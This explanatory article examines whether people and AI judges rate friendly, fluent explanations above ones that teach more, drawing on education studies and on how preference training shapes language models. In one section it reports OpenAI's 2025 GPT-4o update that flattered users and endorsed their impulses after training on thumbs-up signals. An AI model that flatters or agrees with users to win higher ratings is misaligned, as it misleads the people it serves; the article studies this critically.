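# Do raters reward explanations that feel approachable even when they teach less?

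## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

A rating of an explanation is a score that a person or an AI system gives it for qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. Students rate lectures, chatbot users click a thumbs-up, and AI companies pay people to say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write answers that score well. Psychologists and education researchers have reasons to doubt that readers learn more from the explanations they like, an assumption made by anyone who relies on the scores. An explanation can feel *approachable*, meaning friendly, familiar and easy, but teach no more than a drier one. Warm language, analogies with familiar things and wording that gives human wishes to objects can all produce that feeling. If raters reward these features more than their effect on learning justifies,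 training on ratings could produce AI systems that are more enjoyable to learn from but teach less.

### One circuit, four explanations

A battery, one bulb and two wires can be joined in a single loop. Because the loop has no branches, the current is the same everywhere in it, according to the teaching site The Physics Classroom. The battery's voltage and the total resistance determine the size of the current. A writer could explain this to a beginner in at least four ways.

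| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | A battery, a bulb and two wires form a single loop. The current is the same at every point of the loop. Its size depends on the battery's voltage and on the total resistance in the loop: the more resistance, the less current. The more current passes through the bulb, the more brightly it shines. |
| Warm | Circuits puzzle almost everyone at first, so don't worry if this takes you a second reading. Your battery, bulb and two wires form a single loop, and the current is the same at every point of it. Its size depends on your battery's voltage and on the total resistance in the loop: the more resistance, the less current. And the more current passes through your bulb, the more brightly it shines. You've got this! |
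| Water-pipe analogy | Picture a pump pushing water round a closed ring of pipe with one narrow stretch. The same amount of water passes every point each second, and the flow depends on the pump and on how much narrow pipe there is in the whole ring. In a circuit the battery is the pump, the bulb is the narrow stretch and the current is the flow: the same everywhere, and smaller when there is more resistance. The more current passes through the bulb, the more brightly it shines. |
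| Electrons with wishes | The electrons in the wire want to reach the battery's positive terminal. A higher voltage makes them keener, and resistance anywhere in the loop holds all of them back. They move round together, so the current is the same at every point: the more resistance they have to fight, the less current. The more current passes through the bulb, the more brightly it shines. |

The physics is the same in all four versions. The water version might help, since a reader can picture a second narrow stretch slowing the whole ring, but the analogy fails at a cut, where water spills out but current stops. The electron version might leave a reader imagining that the electrons arrive tired at the next bulb. Both are guesses, and asking readers which version they liked would not show whether either is right.

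A test question might show how much a reader learned from an explanation. In one published by the Institute of Physics (IOP), a bulb shines brightly in a circuit, and someone adds a second, identical bulb in series (in the same loop). The question is how bright the bulbs are now. Both are equally bright, but dimmer than the single bulb was, because two bulbs have more resistance than one and so the current is smaller. It falls from V/R to V/2R, if one ignores the somewhat lower resistance of a cooler filament. None of the four versions contains this answer. A reader who remembers only that "the current is the same at every point" can't work it out without also using the rule about total resistance.

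In the second half of the question, pupils choose a reason. One wrong option is that the first bulb uses up some of the current and leaves less for the next. A pupil who believes this should expect the first bulb to be brighter. Another is that the two bulbs now have to share the current. This one is more awkward for the examiner, because a pupil who believes it can still predict the brightness correctly.

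### What the terms mean

The belief that a bulb uses up current is a *misconception*, a belief that conflicts with the accepted scientific explanation and leads to predictable wrong answers. Engelhardt and Beichner, in *Students' understanding of direct current resistive electrical circuits*, built common misconceptions into the wrong options of a 29-question test and gave it to 1,135 American high-school and university students, whose average score was 48%. They then interviewed 28 students, who relied most on the misconception that a battery supplies the same current whatever the circuit contains. Someone who believes this could find any of the four versions perfectly clear and still be wrong about the second bulb.

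Physics educators disagree about how stable such beliefs are. Bauman, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Student conceptual resources for understanding electric circuits*, analysed 1,557 written responses from university students and treat student ideas as pieces of knowledge that different contexts bring to mind. In their view, a half-formed idea can be a starting point for the correct theory as well as an obstacle to it. A student who misses one question may therefore answer the next one correctly, which is a good reason not to judge learning by a single item.

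*Retention* is recalling what an explanation taught. *Transfer* is using it on a problem the explanation did not cover, as the second-bulb question requires. Transfer comes in degrees. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught adults to write equations for the fencing around a plot of land. Some test questions were harder versions of the practice problems (two gates in the fence instead of one), while another asked people to combine several features at once.

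*Measured learning* is how well a learner does on a test after studying an explanation, compared with a control group or with an earlier test. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) calculates it as the average score of people who studied an explanation minus the average score of a similar group who studied only examples. A positive result larger than chance would produce means that the explanation taught something, and a negative result means that people would have done better without it.

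Ratings come in several kinds too. *Perceived clarity* is how clear and easy to follow a rater finds an explanation. A *judgment of learning* is a learner's own estimate of how much they have learned or will remember. Memory researchers usually ask for it as a likelihood. In an example from the review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, people study pairs of faces and names, then estimate their chance of recalling each name when they see the face. Asher and colleagues asked more loosely whether the instruction had prepared people well to answer questions on the topic, and asked separately whether the feedback was helpful.

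"Helpful" is the vaguest of these words. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), participants rated a general-purpose AI assistant as more helpful than TestCompass, a tool that recommends what to test in a program but leaves students to write the tests. Those with the assistant had no statistically significant advantage in how many of the program's requirements their tests covered. The paper suggests that people may have been rating the convenience of getting a task done. The study compared ratings with task performance in a single session, so it could not show which tool taught more.

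### Who does the rating

A *rater* is the learner, expert, paid annotator or AI system that scores an explanation. How useful a score is depends on what the rater can observe.

Learners are the only raters who are doing the learning themselves, so they know whether and where they got lost. But they usually rate an explanation while it is still in front of them or fresh in mind. Koriat and Bjork (2005) point out in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* that learners can see the answer while studying but not during the test. Learners who fail to allow for this difference will feel more competent than their test results show.

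An expert, such as an experienced physics teacher, can check that the text is correct and may remember how many pupils think that bulbs consume current, but cannot read it as someone who does not yet know the answer. Psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes to its participants an experiment in which people went through a list of facts, each known to about half the population. Those who knew a fact overestimated how many other people knew it.

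Paid annotators typically see a question and two answers, and pick one. If the question is about series circuits, annotators who already understand them have nothing to learn from either answer and have to guess how well it would teach a beginner. Annotators who do not understand circuits can notice whether an answer seems to help them, but cannot tell whether it has left them with a false belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, also argue that many annotators hold no settled preference and construct one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Views about harm are probably less stable than views about whether a paragraph on circuits is easy to follow, so the figure does not carry over directly.

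An AI system used as a rater, or *AI judge*, is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It relies on the text and on what it learned in training about texts and their readers. A school-level explanation of electric current teaches it nothing new, and telling models to act as if they knew less has worked badly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and found that models told to play a weaker student kept solving the problems. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models imitating novices produced reasoning that was too coherent and overestimated how often real learners would get a step right. More capable models have more knowledge to set aside, so general progress in AI seems unlikely to fix this by itself.

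### Three claims of different strength

People who distrust ratings may be making any of three claims, and evidence that establishes one can be far from enough to establish another.

The weakest claim is that ratings do not reflect differences in learning. Random noise in the ratings would be enough to make this true. To show it, a researcher needs ratings and test scores for the same explanations, and a case where one explanation teaches more but is not rated higher. Ai and colleagues come close to showing this with AI judges. The judges scored explanations from an automated system above hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. In a trial with human learners, the automated explanations gave no advantage over studying alone, while short texts by experts helped those who had started out stronger. Ai and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the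 templates covered different subjects (a game and a sorting method) from the trial, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A stronger claim is that raters reward features that do not help people learn. To test it, researchers must vary one feature and keep the rest of the explanation the same. The neuroscience study did this by giving readers good and bad explanations of the same finding, with or without an irrelevant sentence about brain scans. Researchers must also test what readers learned. The claim is supported if the version with the feature gets higher ratings but the same test scores, with enough participants to rule out a worthwhile gain in learning. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) found that learners rated AI feedback clearer and simpler than educators' feedback and learned about as much from either. This fits the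 claim, but the two kinds of feedback differed in more than one feature, so the study can't show which one raised the ratings.

The fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues shows how hard it is to establish that explanations do not help learning. They took 400 adults who could not yet set up a basic equation of this type and gave them one of four kinds of feedback after each practice problem: the correct equation alone, the equation with a general explanation, the equation and explanation with a note on the person's own error, or a chat with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions. The three groups that got some explanation rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than the group that saw only the answer, and their judgments of learning were 0.33 higher, but their test scores did not differ reliably from that group's. The published statistics still imply a gain of about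 0.19 standard deviations on the questions closest to the practice, with a margin of error that includes both zero and a gain almost as large as the effect on ratings. The ratings also tracked learning in one respect: people with the questioning tutor gave higher ratings than those who only read explanations, and they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on those same questions, though no better on the other two types of question.

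The strongest claim is that ratings reward features that harm learning. Supporting it requires a reversal within one study, where the version people rate higher leaves them with lower test scores. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports a reversal in introductory college physics. Students were randomly assigned to active classes or to lectures by highly rated instructors, and those in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. Both groups had the same content and handouts but spent the class doing different things. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a friendly sentence or a water-pipe analogy can produce the same reversal.

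### The argument in four premises

The worry about training AI systems on ratings has four parts:

1. Ratings follow perceived clarity more closely than they follow learning.
2. Approachable features raise perceived clarity.
3. Those features add nothing to learning, or reduce it.
4. Training pushes language models hard towards whatever ratings favour.

If all four hold, training trades understanding for perceived clarity.

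The third premise is the easiest to challenge. Teachers use analogies because they think analogies teach, and if a good one improves test scores, raters are right to favour it. The premise also covers two cases with different consequences. If warmth or a metaphor reduces learning, the conclusion follows quite directly. If it has no effect on learning, training on ratings produces decoration, and readers lose understanding only where the decoration takes the place of something useful, such as a worked example. The premise leaves out a third possibility, that a feature might help learning a little and raise ratings a lot. A model trained on those ratings would then use the feature too often, even though it is good in moderation.

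The fourth premise depends on how developers use ratings. *Preference training* adjusts a language model so that it produces answers that raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard recipe in three steps. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them because there are too many for people to read, and the developers' software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. None of these steps tests what a reader has learned. If raters slightly favour encouraging phrases, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to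 the language model.

Preference training is only one of the methods developers now use to finish a model. Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style, and lists it alongside training on example answers and a newer method that rewards answers a program can check. A program can confirm that the current in a circuit is half an ampere, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a reader has understood why, so raters will probably continue to judge an explanation's style.

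User ratings can change a model's behaviour considerably. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers and which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, so the episode does not isolate the effect of ratings. It also concerned agreeableness rather than approachability, and nobody measured what users learned.

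## Why learners misjudge how much a lesson taught them

Psychologists have spent half a century testing the first premise, that ratings follow perceived clarity more closely than learning, on human teachers. In a typical experiment, students attend a lesson, rate it or estimate how much they learned, and then take a test. The results support the premise for several kinds of lesson, but students sometimes judge correctly, and those cases suggest when ratings can be trusted.

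### Ease as a clue

Students can't directly observe what they will remember later, so they predict their test scores from clues available now, such as how hard the topic seems, how the practice questions went and how easily they took in the explanation. Psychologists call this ease of taking in information *processing fluency*.

How easy a lesson feels is often a sensible clue to how much it taught. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made a passage harder to read by making it less coherent. Readers were less confident that they would remember it, and they did remember less. Similarly, someone who struggles through a disorganised page on electric circuits and expects to do badly on the test is probably right.

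Learners misjudge how much they have learned when something makes material easier to take in without making it easier to remember. In other experiments that Carpenter and colleagues review, people expected to remember words in a large font better than words in a small one, but they didn't. They made the same mistake with foreign words that came with a picture instead of an English translation.

Students can even learn less from practice that feels easier. If they repeat a fact several times in a row, it stays fresh in mind and feels well learned. If they spread the repetitions out, each attempt is harder, but they remember more in the long run. Kornell and Bjork (2008) had students try both methods. The students learned more from the spread-out practice but believed the bunched practice had worked better.

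According to Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, the font effect appears when people see some material in each format, and usually disappears when they see only one. In AI training, an annotator who chooses between two answers is always making a comparison, unlike a student with one textbook, so choices between pairs may be more exposed to this error than single scores. This is only an inference, since the font experiments did not involve annotators.

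### Smooth lectures and halting ones

To test whether ease misleads students about how much a lecture taught them, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues kept the content fixed and changed the delivery in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013). An instructor recorded the same 65-second script twice. In one video she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly.

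Students rated the instructor an average of 4.2 out of 5 in the smooth video and 1.5 in the halting one. In the first experiment, with 42 students, those who saw the smooth video also rated their own learning higher, at 3.48 against 1.76. Both groups recalled about the same amount. Students who saw the halting video predicted their recall fairly well, while those who saw the smooth one expected to recall about twice as much as they did.

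A one-minute video of ten simple ideas may be too short and simple to show how much a poor speaker harms learning, since listeners might get bored or lose track during a longer lesson. Carpenter and colleagues therefore used a 22-minute lecture prepared for a real class, on a theory of how people detect signals. Students saw identical slides and animations and never saw the instructor. She sounded calm and confident in one version, and her speech was full of "ums", pauses and unfinished sentences in the other. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with different students and a longer wait before the test each time. The table gives the average predicted and actual scores.

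| Time of test | Students analysed | Predicted score, smooth / halting | Actual score, smooth / halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a minute later | 70 | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% |
| Ten minutes later | 102 | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% |
| Next day | 91 | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% |

In all three experiments, students rated the smooth instructor as more effective, by 0.5 to 1.25 standard deviations, but their predictions hardly differed between the two versions of the lecture. The only gap in test scores larger than chance would readily produce was the next-day advantage for the smooth lecture. The next-day students had also rated their learning higher after the smooth version (3.32 against 2.77 out of 5), so their feeling was correct on the test most like a real exam.

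That advantage did not reappear in a similar experiment. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, used a 31-minute lecture in which students could see the speaker. Students again rated the teaching higher in the smooth version, and this time they also estimated that they had learned more. Test scores did not differ between the versions, either immediately or a day later.

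The smooth voice may have failed to raise predictions in the 22-minute lecture because most students who heard it did not rely heavily on the instructor when predicting their scores. When Carpenter and colleagues asked the next-day students what they had based their predictions on, most cited the difficulty of the material and their own ability to learn. Only 12 of the 44 who heard the smooth version said they had relied heavily on the instructor, and these 12 predicted clearly higher scores than they got. The 21 students who relied on the halting instructor did not. These groups are small and sorted by the students' own answers, so they offer only a hint. But the explanation is plausible, since someone predicting a score can think about the material, while someone rating an explanation has to think about how the explainer did.

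In the same experiments, students within each group who predicted higher scores tended to get them, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.44 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). These correlations don't necessarily show that students could judge how well a video taught them, because students who usually do well on tests can predict a good score whichever video they have watched. Knowing their own ability helps students decide whether to study more, but it doesn't help them identify the better of two explanations, which is what AI developers need ratings for.

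A polished lecture could have benefits that a test on one lecture would miss. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) found that a smooth delivery made students think they had learned more without raising their test scores, but it also made them more interested in the material and more willing to attend the class. Students who keep attending may well know more by the end of term. Telling some students beforehand that the instructor was experienced and others that she was not had no significant effect on how much they thought they had learned.

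### When the better lesson feels worse

The lecture experiments mostly found a difference in ratings without a matching difference in learning. The reversal in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* is a stronger result. The study involved 149 Harvard students in the twelfth week of two introductory mechanics courses. Each student attended one active class and one lecture, so the researchers could compare the same student under both formats. Half the students had the active class on static equilibrium (why things stay put), and the other half had it on fluids.

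The two kinds of class differed only in how students worked through the sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved them while the students filled in the solutions on a handout. In the active class, students first tried the problems in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solutions. At the end, students said how much they agreed that they had learned a great deal, and took a 12-question test written by an author who had not seen the teaching materials.

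Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, enough to lift an average student above about two-thirds of the class. Yet they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. They took being stuck on a problem as a sign that they weren't learning.

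The survey also gives fairly direct support to the first premise. Students who thought the instructor was effective reported more learning, and once the researchers took this into account, the type of class, active or lecture, made no significant difference to how much learning students reported. In further interviews, students described effective teaching mainly as clear explanations, good organisation and a smooth flow. So students who found the teaching clearer tended to feel they had learned more. However, they answered both questions on the same form at the same time, so a good mood might have raised both ratings.

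Students in ordinary courses feel much the same way about active classes. Park, Harlow and colleagues (2021), in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, surveyed 4,257 students in 25 science and mathematics classes at one American university. In the classes that were mostly lectures, 77% of students felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in those with a lot of group work. Students thought better of group work when they felt that the instructor ran it well. Park and colleagues did not test how much students had learned, so those in the active classes may in fact have learned less.

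Inglis (2019) describes an example closer to a written explanation. E-Proofs are on-screen presentations of a mathematical proof with commentary. Students who used them learned less but felt that they had learned more. Inglis attributes this to a lack of effort, since students benefit from having to construct explanations themselves and the e-Proofs did that for them. Students' comments, their numerical ratings and expert reviews were all favorable, and only a test of learning showed that they were misleading. Expertise seems to offer little protection, perhaps because experts check whether every step is present and clearly explained, which is true of an e-Proof.

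In both the Harvard classes and the e-Proofs, students learned less when someone else did the thinking for them. A chatbot answer that gives a complete solution has the same advantage in ratings over one that asks the reader to try a step first. But raters don't always prefer the complete solution. In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues, learners gave their highest ratings to the tutor that asked questions.

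### Entertaining lectures and popular courses

The best-known evidence against student ratings is a hoax that Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly described in a 1973 article. They introduced a Hollywood actor to an audience of medical educators as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. The actor had prepared a one-hour lecture on game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, from a five-page magazine article. On the researchers' instructions, he filled it with contradictions, vague references and irrelevant funny stories. According to Carpenter and colleagues, over 90% of the audience found the lecture interesting and well organised, and nobody reported suspecting a trick.

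Naftulin and colleagues concluded that satisfied students may have only "the illusion of having learned", but their questionnaire never asked people whether they had learned anything. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed university students the original film and asked them that question. They also tried to rule out other reasons for the high marks by dropping the flattering introduction, replacing yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, turning positive questions into negative ones and warning students about the temptation to agree with everything (Kurtz, 2014, *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*). They showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory as well. All these groups still rated Dr Fox favourably, but almost all the students said they had learned nothing from him.

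Students can therefore enjoy a lecture, call it well organised and still know that it had no content. The wording of questions on a rating form matters a good deal, because "Was this clear?" and "Did you learn anything?" can get opposite answers about the same lecture. However, lectures with no content are rare, and students may find it harder to notice that a lecture contains only half of what it should.

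A further Dr Fox experiment tested this. According to a summary that Discover reprinted, 207 students watched lectures that differed in how much they covered and in how "seductive" (lively and expressive) the speaker was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. They gave higher ratings to lively lectures and also learned more from them, so they were right to reward liveliness. Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, in *Teacher’s nonverbal expressiveness boosts students’ attitudes and achievements*, likewise found that expressive teachers raised both ratings and test scores. But students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more only when the speaker was dull. When the speaker was lively, coverage didn't affect their ratings, though it still affected how much they learned. Chatbots write smoothly nearly all the time, so if readers respond to polished text as these students did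 to a lively speaker, ratings may be least sensitive to content in the answers that developers want to compare.

Ratings of whole university courses provide a much larger body of evidence. The best studies compare parallel groups, or sections, of one course, taught by many instructors with the same syllabus and exam. If students learn more from the instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores. Cohen combined 68 such comparisons in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) and found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and achievement. Universities have relied on this result for decades to defend using ratings.

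Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argue in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that the figure is an artefact of small studies. Many of the studies compared ten sections or fewer, and with so few, only a very large correlation is statistically significant. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the small studies they publish tend to be those that found a large correlation, by luck or otherwise. Some reported correlations of about 0.9, which is implausibly high for something as messy as teaching. The largest study in the collection, with 190 sections, found a correlation of 0.04.

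Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between ratings and exam results, which fell to 0.12 when they corrected for the excess of large results among small studies. At 0.12, ratings account for between 1% and 2% of the differences in exam results between sections. Some of that may reflect who was in the class, since stronger students get better marks and may also be more satisfied. In the 34 studies that allowed for students' earlier ability or knowledge, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.07. Cohen also found that, among full-time teachers, ratings and achievement were more closely related when students already knew their final grades, so some students may have rated their teachers higher because they got good grades.

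Uttl and colleagues' conclusion that ratings and learning are unrelated is a little too strong. An average exam score reflects luck and the mix of students as well as the teaching, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Instructors who share a syllabus and an exam also may not differ much in how much they teach. Still, the data make Cohen's figure very hard to defend. A department that used ratings to choose between two people teaching the same course would do hardly better than chance.

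### A clear explanation of the wrong physics

Researchers can also keep the delivery constant and make the content wrong. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two videos introducing the concept of force, each a little over two minutes long. Both used the same narrator, the same stick figures, similar sentences and the same example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop. In the correct video, a force changes how an object moves, and friction slows the ball. In the incorrect video, a moving object stores force, and the ball stops when its force runs out. This misconception is common and fits everyday experience, since a bicycle does stop when the rider stops pedalling.

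The 149 participants were trainee primary-school teachers in Germany, most of whom had dropped physics before their last three years of school. Each watched one of the videos and answered nine questions before and after it. They received two scores from 0 to 1, one for choosing correct answers and one for choosing answers that fit the misconception. The correct video raised the average score for correct answers from 0.45 to 0.63, while the faulty one left it almost unchanged (0.48 before, 0.50 after). The average misconception score stayed at about a third after the correct video but rose from 0.34 to 0.65 after the faulty one.

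Participants also said whether the video was scientifically correct and easy to understand, whether they now understood force, and whether they needed to learn more about it. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer combined the answers into one score for belief in one's own understanding, where 1 is the strongest belief and 5 the weakest. Both groups were very confident. The group that had just learned something false from the faulty video averaged 1.66, and the group that watched the correct video averaged 1.71, a difference that chance could easily produce.

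Kulgemeyer and Wittwer expected the faulty video to make viewers more confident, because it agrees with everyday experience. It didn't, so the experiment is evidence that beginners failed to notice the fault, but not that they preferred the faulty video. With only 149 people, it could have missed a small preference. The viewers understood the video and weren't careless, but to discover that it was wrong they needed the physics they were watching it to learn. They may also have trusted it more because it came from their university. YouTube videos have no such guarantee, yet a German one that Kulgemeyer and Wittwer criticise for suggesting that a car has "a lot of force" had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes in June 2021.

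In AI training, factual mistakes of this kind are probably easier to deal with than correct explanations that teach little, because expert raters can catch the mistakes.

### Do experienced learners judge better?

If misjudging a lesson is mainly a beginner's problem, developers could address it by choosing raters who know the subject. The Harvard study offers some support for this idea. Among students who had scored higher on a physics test at the start of the course, the feeling of learning was more closely related to their result on the test after the lesson, though the statistical evidence for this difference was only moderate. The researchers argue that people need some knowledge of a subject to recognise what they don't know about it, so novices rely on cues such as the smoothness of the lecture.

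The clearest counter-example to the Harvard result comes from medical students. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar experiment with 146 second-year students in Texas. Each student attended one lecture and one active session, on high blood pressure and reading heart traces, with the same slides and patient cases in both formats. In the active sessions, teams discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the active sessions, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher, a difference as large as the one at Harvard but in the opposite direction.

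Boedeker and colleagues suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. The students had also worked in teams throughout their first year, so the format was familiar. A simpler possibility is that the active sessions felt easier than the ones at Harvard, because discussing a multiple-choice question for two minutes is much less of a struggle than working on an unfamiliar mechanics problem. If so, the medical students could have been judging their learning by how easy the lesson felt, as other learners do, and the more effective lesson was also a pleasant one.

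The detailed results suggest that trusting students' experience as a measure of learning is premature. The weaker half of the class, by first-year grades, gained about 0.48 standard deviations on the test from the active format, while the stronger half gained only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the stronger students' feeling of learning rose by 0.48, not significantly less than the weaker students' 0.64. The students' ratings would have led the medical school to the right format, but not because each student could sense how much it had helped.

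Teaching students about the problem may help a little. In a later Harvard course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term explaining that a smooth lecture can create a false feeling of learning. By the end, over 65% of students said they had come to think better of active teaching. But there was no comparison group, and students often warm to a method as they get used to it, so the talk may not have caused the change. The survey also didn't ask whether students had become better at judging how much they had learned, so it's unclear whether a similar talk would help paid annotators judge explanations better.

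All these studies varied how a teacher spoke, how much work students did or whether the content was sound. None tested adding a friendly sentence to an explanation or using an analogy, such as comparing a circuit to a water pipe. A confident voice makes a lecture easier to follow, but encouragement adds words without simplifying the physics, and an analogy gives the reader a second system to keep track of. Readers might reward encouragement or an analogy because it is likeable or familiar, whether or not it makes the explanation easier. A good analogy might also teach them something that smooth delivery would not convey.

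## Warm and conversational tone

In small amounts, a personal tone seems to help people learn, and people choosing between chatbot answers don't favour a human-like tone as much as one might expect. Both findings weaken the suspicion that warmth pleases readers without teaching them anything. That suspicion is reasonable, because adding a friendly phrase is the easiest way to make an explanation approachable and doesn't require the writer to understand the subject any better.

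### Warmth and its neighbours

*Warmth* is friendly, personal or encouraging language directed at the reader. It often appears with other features that are easily confused with it. The table shows how each would change the same plain sentence about bulbs in a single loop.

| Feature | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None (plain) | The current is the same at every point of the loop. |
| Warmth | Don't worry if this surprises you: the current is the same at every point of your loop. |
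| Simplicity | The current is the same all the way round. |
| Enthusiasm | Amazingly, the current is the same at every single point of the loop! |
| Flattery | Only a brilliant student would ask about this: the current is the same at every point of the loop. |
| Agreement | You're right, the first bulb uses up some of the current. |

Warmth is different from simplicity, enthusiasm, flattery and agreement. Simplicity makes a sentence easier for anyone to read. Enthusiasm is about the subject, and a lecturer can be thrilled by electricity while ignoring the students. Flattery is praise the reader hasn't earned. Agreement changes the content, and agreeing with a reader who believes the first bulb uses up current would make the explanation false. A warm explanation can still disagree: "Lots of people think the first bulb uses up current, and it's a reasonable guess, but it doesn't."

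*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions. By that definition, a patient correction could count as warm even if it contains no friendly phrases. Other studies vary only pronouns, or an instructor's smile and voice, so two experiments on "warmth" may have little in common.

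### Learning from "your lungs"

The mildest kind of warmth is a conversational style. The educational psychologist Mayer (2025) illustrates it with the script of a narrated animation about breathing, where "the diaphragm" and "the lungs" in the formal version become "your diaphragm" and "your lungs" in the conversational one. Mayer's *personalisation principle* holds that people learn more deeply from a conversational style. The principle was supported in 13 of 15 tests, with a median effect of one standard deviation, enough to lift an average learner above 84% of the comparison group.

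Few changes to teaching materials have effects that large. *Designing instructional text in a conversational style* (Ginns, Martin and Marsh, 2013), a broader review, found smaller ones. It pooled experiments that addressed the learner directly, used politer requests or made the author's views and personality more visible, and it examined both ratings and measured learning.

| Outcome | Average effect of conversational style, in standard deviations |
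|---|---|
| Rating: the material is friendly | 0.46 |
| Rating: I processed the material effectively | 0.62 |
| Rating: the material helped me learn | 0.16 (not reliable) |
| Rating: the material is interesting | 0.15 (not reliable) |
| Test: retention | 0.30 |
| Test: transfer | 0.54 |

The gain in transfer suggests that the style did more than help people memorise sentences. That gain would lift an average learner above about 70% of the comparison group.

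Learners noticed that the conversational text was friendlier, but they didn't reliably say that it had helped them more, although on average it had. Asking them "Did this help you learn?" would therefore have given the conversational style too little credit, whereas critics of ratings worry about giving it too much. However, the ratings rest on much less evidence than the test scores. According to *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*, the friendliness figure comes from 5 comparisons and the processing figure from 4, compared with 30 for retention and 25 for transfer.

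The effects on learning were small and not statistically significant in studies longer than 35 minutes, perhaps because learners stop noticing the style. *Spoken language*, the Australian Catholic University's guide for teachers, reports some signs of publication bias in the review, so the true averages may be lower. The margin of error for transfer runs from 0.25 to 0.83, so the effect could be modest or large.

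The effect of personal wording also depends on the subject. Almeida (2024), in *More personal but not better*, notes that in some studies of distressing health information, people learned less from the personal version. A phrase like "the tumour in your throat" may be a poor way to teach anatomy. *Research on the influence of personalized principles in AR educational resources* found that personal wording helped some learners with neutral material. With negative material, the group that got formal wording scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

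### Why a pronoun might matter

*Underlying Processes of an Inverted Personalization Effect in Multimedia Learning* describes two explanations for the effect. One is that people organise information better when they relate it to themselves, which a phrase like "your eye" helps them do. The other, *social agency theory*, is that personal wording makes a text feel like a conversation. Readers then assume, as they would in a conversation, that someone is trying to tell them something, so they make an effort to understand it and process the lesson more deeply.

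In *Toward the role of social agency in explaining the personalization effect*, Lindhaus, Bolin and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation. They changed "the" to "your" in 60 places in a 915-word German text about the human eye. In one experiment, 66 university students read either the original or the changed version online. In a second, 77 tenth-graders read one of the two in a biology lesson. Both groups then rated the text and answered questions that required drawing inferences from it or applying it to new problems.

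Both groups rated the personal version as more conversational than the formal one. On a 6-point scale, university students gave it 3.69 against 2.46, and school students gave it 3.40 against 2.72. According to the theory, a sense of conversation produces learning only if it makes students more involved in the task. Neither group reported more involvement with the personal version or scored reliably higher on comprehension or transfer.

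Readers of the personal version also didn't think its author had tried harder to make the text understandable, which was the study's closest measure of perceived clarity. They were no more overconfident about their answers than the other readers, so this kind of warmth doesn't seem to create the false sense of learning that a fluent lecture can. Lindhaus and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect an effect of 0.42 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. An earlier experiment with the same text had found a benefit, so this result doesn't overturn the pooled findings, but it suggests that a conversational feel isn't enough by itself.

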